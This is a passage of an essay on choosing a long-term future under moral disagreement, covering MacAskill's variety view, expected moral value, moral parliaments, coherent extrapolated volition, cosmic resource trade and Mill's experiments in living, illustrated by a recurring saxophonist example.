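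MacAskill replies that people who value variety have to accept some dependence of this kind, because a world's variety depends on how its lives differ from one another. On his view, the dependence arises only between very similar experiences. If trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new to creating another replica. This is a good reply for the Egypt case, but Häberli answers that the view's appeal comes from cases with enormous numbers, so its bad results in such cases should count against it.

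An infinite universe would be a more serious problem. If it is varied enough, every type of experience has already occurred infinitely often, so on this view nothing anyone does can add value. Forethought's draft acknowledges that we may well live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards measuring value with numbers that allow for infinitely small differences, so that a good act still improves the world. This preserves the judgement that helping someone is better than not helping, but it is an odd explanation of why their life matters.

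Other critics do not value variety for its own sake. Lammens thinks people imagine being bored in a uniform world and forget that the welfare figures already include boredom. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and no one's better, since no one in either world benefits from the variety.

In his replies, MacAskill accepts that people who don't share the intuition won't find the view persuasive. He replies to Thornley that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world, as it would if art or unspoilt nature had value of its own. He also returns to the example of someone who chooses a varied life. Some of their future moments contain less pleasure than they might have, but that is no objection to the choice, because the whole life is better. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, the same reasoning applies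 to everyone together.

A person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, but no one lives all the lives in Variety, just as no one both feels Jones's shocks and enjoys the football. Anyone who accepts Rawls's objection to treating a society as one person therefore has the same reason to resist MacAskill's analogy between a varied life and Variety. The analogy works better for utilitarians who already reject that objection, and they are the people most likely to face the monoculture problem.

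### Whether variety protects anyone

Valuing variety seems at first to help people with unusual pleasures. Suppose again that each experience lights only its own cell. Only one person plays the saxophone outdoors, while the neighbours enjoy quiet evenings at home, a cell that already has an intensity of 9. An AI can give one unit of welfare either to the saxophonist or to each of any number of neighbours. The saxophonist's unit adds 0.5 to the total. The neighbours' cell already contributes 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, so their units together add less than 0.1, and the AI chooses the saxophonist.

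But this protects a kind of experience rather than the person having it. If a million digital minds already play outdoors, the saxophonist's evenings add much less to the value of the world, even if they mean just as much to the saxophonist. Replacing the saxophonist with somebody who has the same experiences and the same welfare would not change that value.

If the units on the map are whole lives, an AI may have to help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even when the latter are worse off and would gain more. MacAskill rejects that result, which is a major reason he prefers to count experiences. Counting experiences removes much of the favouritism, because a toothache feels much the same in an unusual life as in a common one. It also makes the individual less important, because the AI considers which experiences exist on the map and not whose they are.

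A commenter, Vitalik, worries that the view would favour giving extra resources to one tycoon over sharing them among a billion people with similar, moderately good lives. MacAskill replies that being richer or happier doesn't by itself make a life a new type, and that if two worlds are equally varied, the more unequal one is never better. He accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is more varied.

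He also says people might have to coordinate to produce variety. If everyone independently chooses the same best life, the world becomes uniform, so people who value variety might agree to live differently. Somebody would then have to live the second-best life. That is fine for volunteers, but a person whom an AI assigned to it could fairly complain, and the added variety would not answer that complaint. A designer could avoid this by using variety only to decide which new minds to create, and leaving existing people free to do what they like, however many others are doing the same.

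## Choosing a future when people disagree about welfare

A designer who has compared these futures may still not know which theory of welfare is true, a kind of doubt philosophers call moral uncertainty. The simplest response, acting on whichever theory seems most likely, can be arbitrary, as Newberry and Ord (2021) show in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Someone with 10% credence (degree of belief) in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism would have to act as an egoist, despite being 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true.

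Following the most likely theory also ignores how much is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a person who is 49% sure that an animal species matters morally would be allowed to cause it massive harm for a very slight human benefit.

### Weighing theories by their stakes

Many philosophers recommend maximising expected moral value. For each option, the AI multiplies the option's value under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. It chooses the option with the highest total.

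Suppose an AI is 95% confident in an objective-list theory and 5% confident in hedonism. It can create a common-sense utopia or spend the same resources on loops of bliss. On the objective-list theory, the utopia is worth 100 and the loops nothing. On hedonism, the utopia is worth 100 and the loops 10,000. The expected values are

Utopia: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 100

Loops: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

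so the AI runs the loops, although it is 95% sure that they are worthless. Any credence in hedonism above 1% would be enough.

Critics call such results fanatical. Defenders can reply that sensible people often act on small chances of disaster, that any cutoff for ignoring small probabilities is arbitrary, and that many ignored risks can add up to a large one. This is a fair reply about risk, but the example also assumes that 100 on one theory equals 100 on the other, and neither theory gives any reason to think so. Comparing different people's welfare raises the same problem, and philosophers have tried the same remedies here, giving each theory's scale an equal range or equal variance.

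To apply them, suppose the AI has a long list of equally likely futures. On the objective-list theory, half of the futures, including the utopia, are worth 100, and the rest are worth 0. On hedonism, the loops are worth 10,000 and every other future is worth 100. The table shows the gap between the utopia and the loops on each theory, multiplied by the AI's credence in that theory.

| How the AI scales the theories | Case for the utopia | Case for the loops | Choice |
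|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as they stand | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 | Loops |
| Equal ranges | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | Utopia |
| Equal variance, 1,000 futures on the list | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.05 × 31.6 = 1.6 | Utopia |
| Equal variance, 10,000 futures on the list | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Loops |

Giving each theory equal variance puts a lot of weight on a theory on which only one rare future matters, so the choice depends on how many other futures are on the list. The Stanford entry makes the same objection in general terms, that there may be no principled way to weight all the possible options.

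*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses an example from astronomy to illustrate a different fault in equal ranges. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On any theory without a ceiling on value, this would have made the best possible future vastly better. Under equal ranges, someone who heard the news would have had to cut that theory's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

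*Better Futures* also compares two gambles using three utilitarian theories. The cautious gamble has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and the ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future but a 10% chance of a terrible one. If the difference between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three theories, the ambitious gamble is far worse than extinction. If the theories are scaled to have equal variance, the two gambles are nearly equal in value. If they are scaled by what pairs of them agree on, the ambitious gamble is much better. The decisions of an AI that maximises expected moral value therefore depend heavily on a choice of scale that almost nobody affected by it would notice.

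This method does little to protect a person with an unusual pleasure. If an AI must choose between one evening of saxophone and a thousand loops, each as pleasant as the evening, and is 95% sure that the loops are worthless, the evening scores 1 and the loops still score 50. If each theory's scores had the same range, the AI would choose the evening, but only while its credence in hedonism was below 50%.

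### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, delegates can first trade votes on one issue for votes on another, propose new options and agree on compromises. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority can't be sure of getting its way under this rule, so it has a reason to bargain.

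In the example above, 95 delegates represent the objective-list theory and five represent hedonism. If they don't reach a deal, there is a 95% chance of the utopia and a 5% chance of the loops. The objective-list delegates expect a value of 95 by their own measure, and the hedonists expect 595 by theirs. Someone then proposes spending 10% of the resources on loops and the rest on the utopia. If losing a tenth of the resources barely harms the utopia, its supporters might value this compromise at 98, while the hedonists value it at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090. All 100 delegates therefore vote for it, and they don't have to agree on how to convert one theory's units into the other's.

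A simpler method would be to divide the resources in proportion to credence in each theory, without any bargaining. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive for charitable donations but show that it can waste all the resources. In their example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to create people. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Buying bed nets against malaria is better than doing nothing under both theories, so representatives of the theories who could bargain would agree to buy nets.

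As with Nash welfare, somebody has to choose what happens if there is no deal. A person can also be unsure whether to hold a parliament or maximise expected value. Philosophers disagree about whether this uncertainty starts an endless regress.

The delegates in the parliament represent theories, so none of them represents the saxophonist directly, though delegates for a preference theory might do so indirectly. They could trade their votes on distant galaxies, which few living people care about, for a promise that existing people keep what they are attached to. That promise is less secure if their theory also counts newly created preferences.

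### What people would want if they knew more

An AI could also start from what people would want if they had thought much harder, as Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would see that, in the relevant sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls working this out "extrapolation". His AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

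Three things make a prediction of someone's extrapolated wish less trustworthy. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and nobody strongly opposes them, a condition Yudkowsky calls coherence. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

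Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. An AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

These rules protect a wish that few people share, as long as it is mainly about their own lives. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, gives the example of pizza toppings. People would never converge on one topping, so the AI should leave the matter alone. For the same reason, someone who plays the saxophone through headphones could continue. The public square is harder, because one person with a strong wish is far less than 10% of 1,001 people. Yudkowsky also came to see the coherence rules as suggestions that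 an extrapolated humanity could replace, so the protection might not last.

*Better Futures* gives reasons to doubt that people's extrapolated wishes would converge on much. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People may also want to reflect in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions. If there are objective moral facts, everyone might discover them and still not want to act on them.

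Arbital replies that the AI should leave alone whatever people don't agree on. If they seem to agree on nothing, not even on wanting to survive, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly. Leaving disputed matters alone works for toppings but not for galaxies, which can't serve everyone's purposes at once. A commenter on the page similarly argues that many people care about what happens in the world, not only about their own lives, and that satisfying any of these wishes takes resources.

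Counting strong minority wishes creates another danger. Arbital suggests a parliament for this purpose, but in a 2023 note Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a version in which a random person becomes dictator if there is no deal. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. So a rule that gives weight to strong wishes in order to protect the saxophonist can't weigh all strong wishes equally.

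The majority might be the problem instead. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people would happily own digital minds as slaves, even after extrapolation. It suggests letting the AI's builders approve or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI would extrapolate again without the parts of people that would ignore others whenever they had the power to. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the builders a veto that the rest of humanity lacks.

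### Dividing the universe and trading

People don't have to agree on one future if there is room for several. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority.

In an example with the Milky Way and 1,000 distant galaxies, a 90% majority values the Milky Way at 95 and each distant galaxy at 0.005, for a total of 100. The minority values every galaxy at 1.

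| | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy split 90 to 10 | 90 | 100.1 |
| The majority get the Milky Way and 100 distant galaxies, and the minority get the other 900 | 95.5 | 900 |

Both groups gain because they want different things. They can also gain by using the same resources for something they both value. Suppose hedonists and people who value wisdom have 100 stars. If they split the stars equally, each group gets 50 stars' worth of what it wants. If they instead fill all 100 with minds that are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these minds 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 90 stars' worth.

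Moorhouse and MacAskill call minds that are both blissful and wise a "hybrid good", but not every pair of groups can find a good that suits both. Suppose Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia. Trade helps least when both groups always want more resources and each wants something very specific. For example, hedonists who want the most efficient loops of pleasure possible would get little from minds that also devote energy to wisdom.

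Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. The future is then worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the best possible future if bad things weigh the same as good ones, but 99 − 100 = −1% if they weigh 100 times as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could easily prevent such threats, since existing laws against blackmail allow many threats that would destroy value. Kinder people may also lose more to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

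The saxophonist would do well in a market in futures if everyone started with a fair share. Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person two and a half, which should be enough to buy a town square. But if only a few people hold power, the saxophonist has nothing to trade. A majority can also ban things it doesn't value. Most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* remarks that a hedonist could regard this as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

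### Finding out by living differently

All these procedures require someone to score futures in advance. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't work out what makes a good life by theorising alone. They differ too much in temperament and abilities, so a society has to learn from what he called "experiments in living". Cosmos Institute uses this argument against MacAskill's Saturation View, which counts variety as a good in itself. Cosmos Institute says variety matters because people develop by meeting different kinds of people and situations, and so discover things worth wanting. It also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's point that nobody can know today what people will only learn tomorrow, and a theorist would need that knowledge to rank distant futures.

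This is a good reason not to rush to fill the universe with any one person's favourite experience, but it doesn't make every ranking of futures useless. Cosmos Institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others, and its argument for freedom depends on that.

Declining to choose a future also favours some futures over others. *Better Futures* points out that groups who save more, or have more children, can come to control most resources without persuading anyone. If two groups start equally rich and their wealth grows at 3% and 2% a year, the first will be about 130 times richer after 500 years. That group may have generous values, but it may also just be more patient. A group that wanted galaxies full of shrines to its founder could win this way, and its success would not be evidence that the shrines were worth having.

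A liberal can respond with taxes, limits on who may claim galaxies, or rules against irreversible experiments. Adopting these policies still means ranking futures, though only by how much freedom they leave people to change their minds. MacAskill has a similar aim. He warns against committing to any particular vision of an ideal future and hopes for "viatopia", a state of society in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions thoughtfully. He and his critics seem to disagree more about whether formulas like his can help people decide later than about what to do now.

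Mill's approach protects the saxophonist's private pleasures most strongly, because nobody has to approve of an experiment or find it valuable. It also lets other people discover that they like the saxophone. But his harm principle doesn't settle the dispute over the square. Digital minds raise a similar problem on a larger scale, because a person who creates a million of them to try out a new way of living is experimenting with the minds' lives as well as their own.
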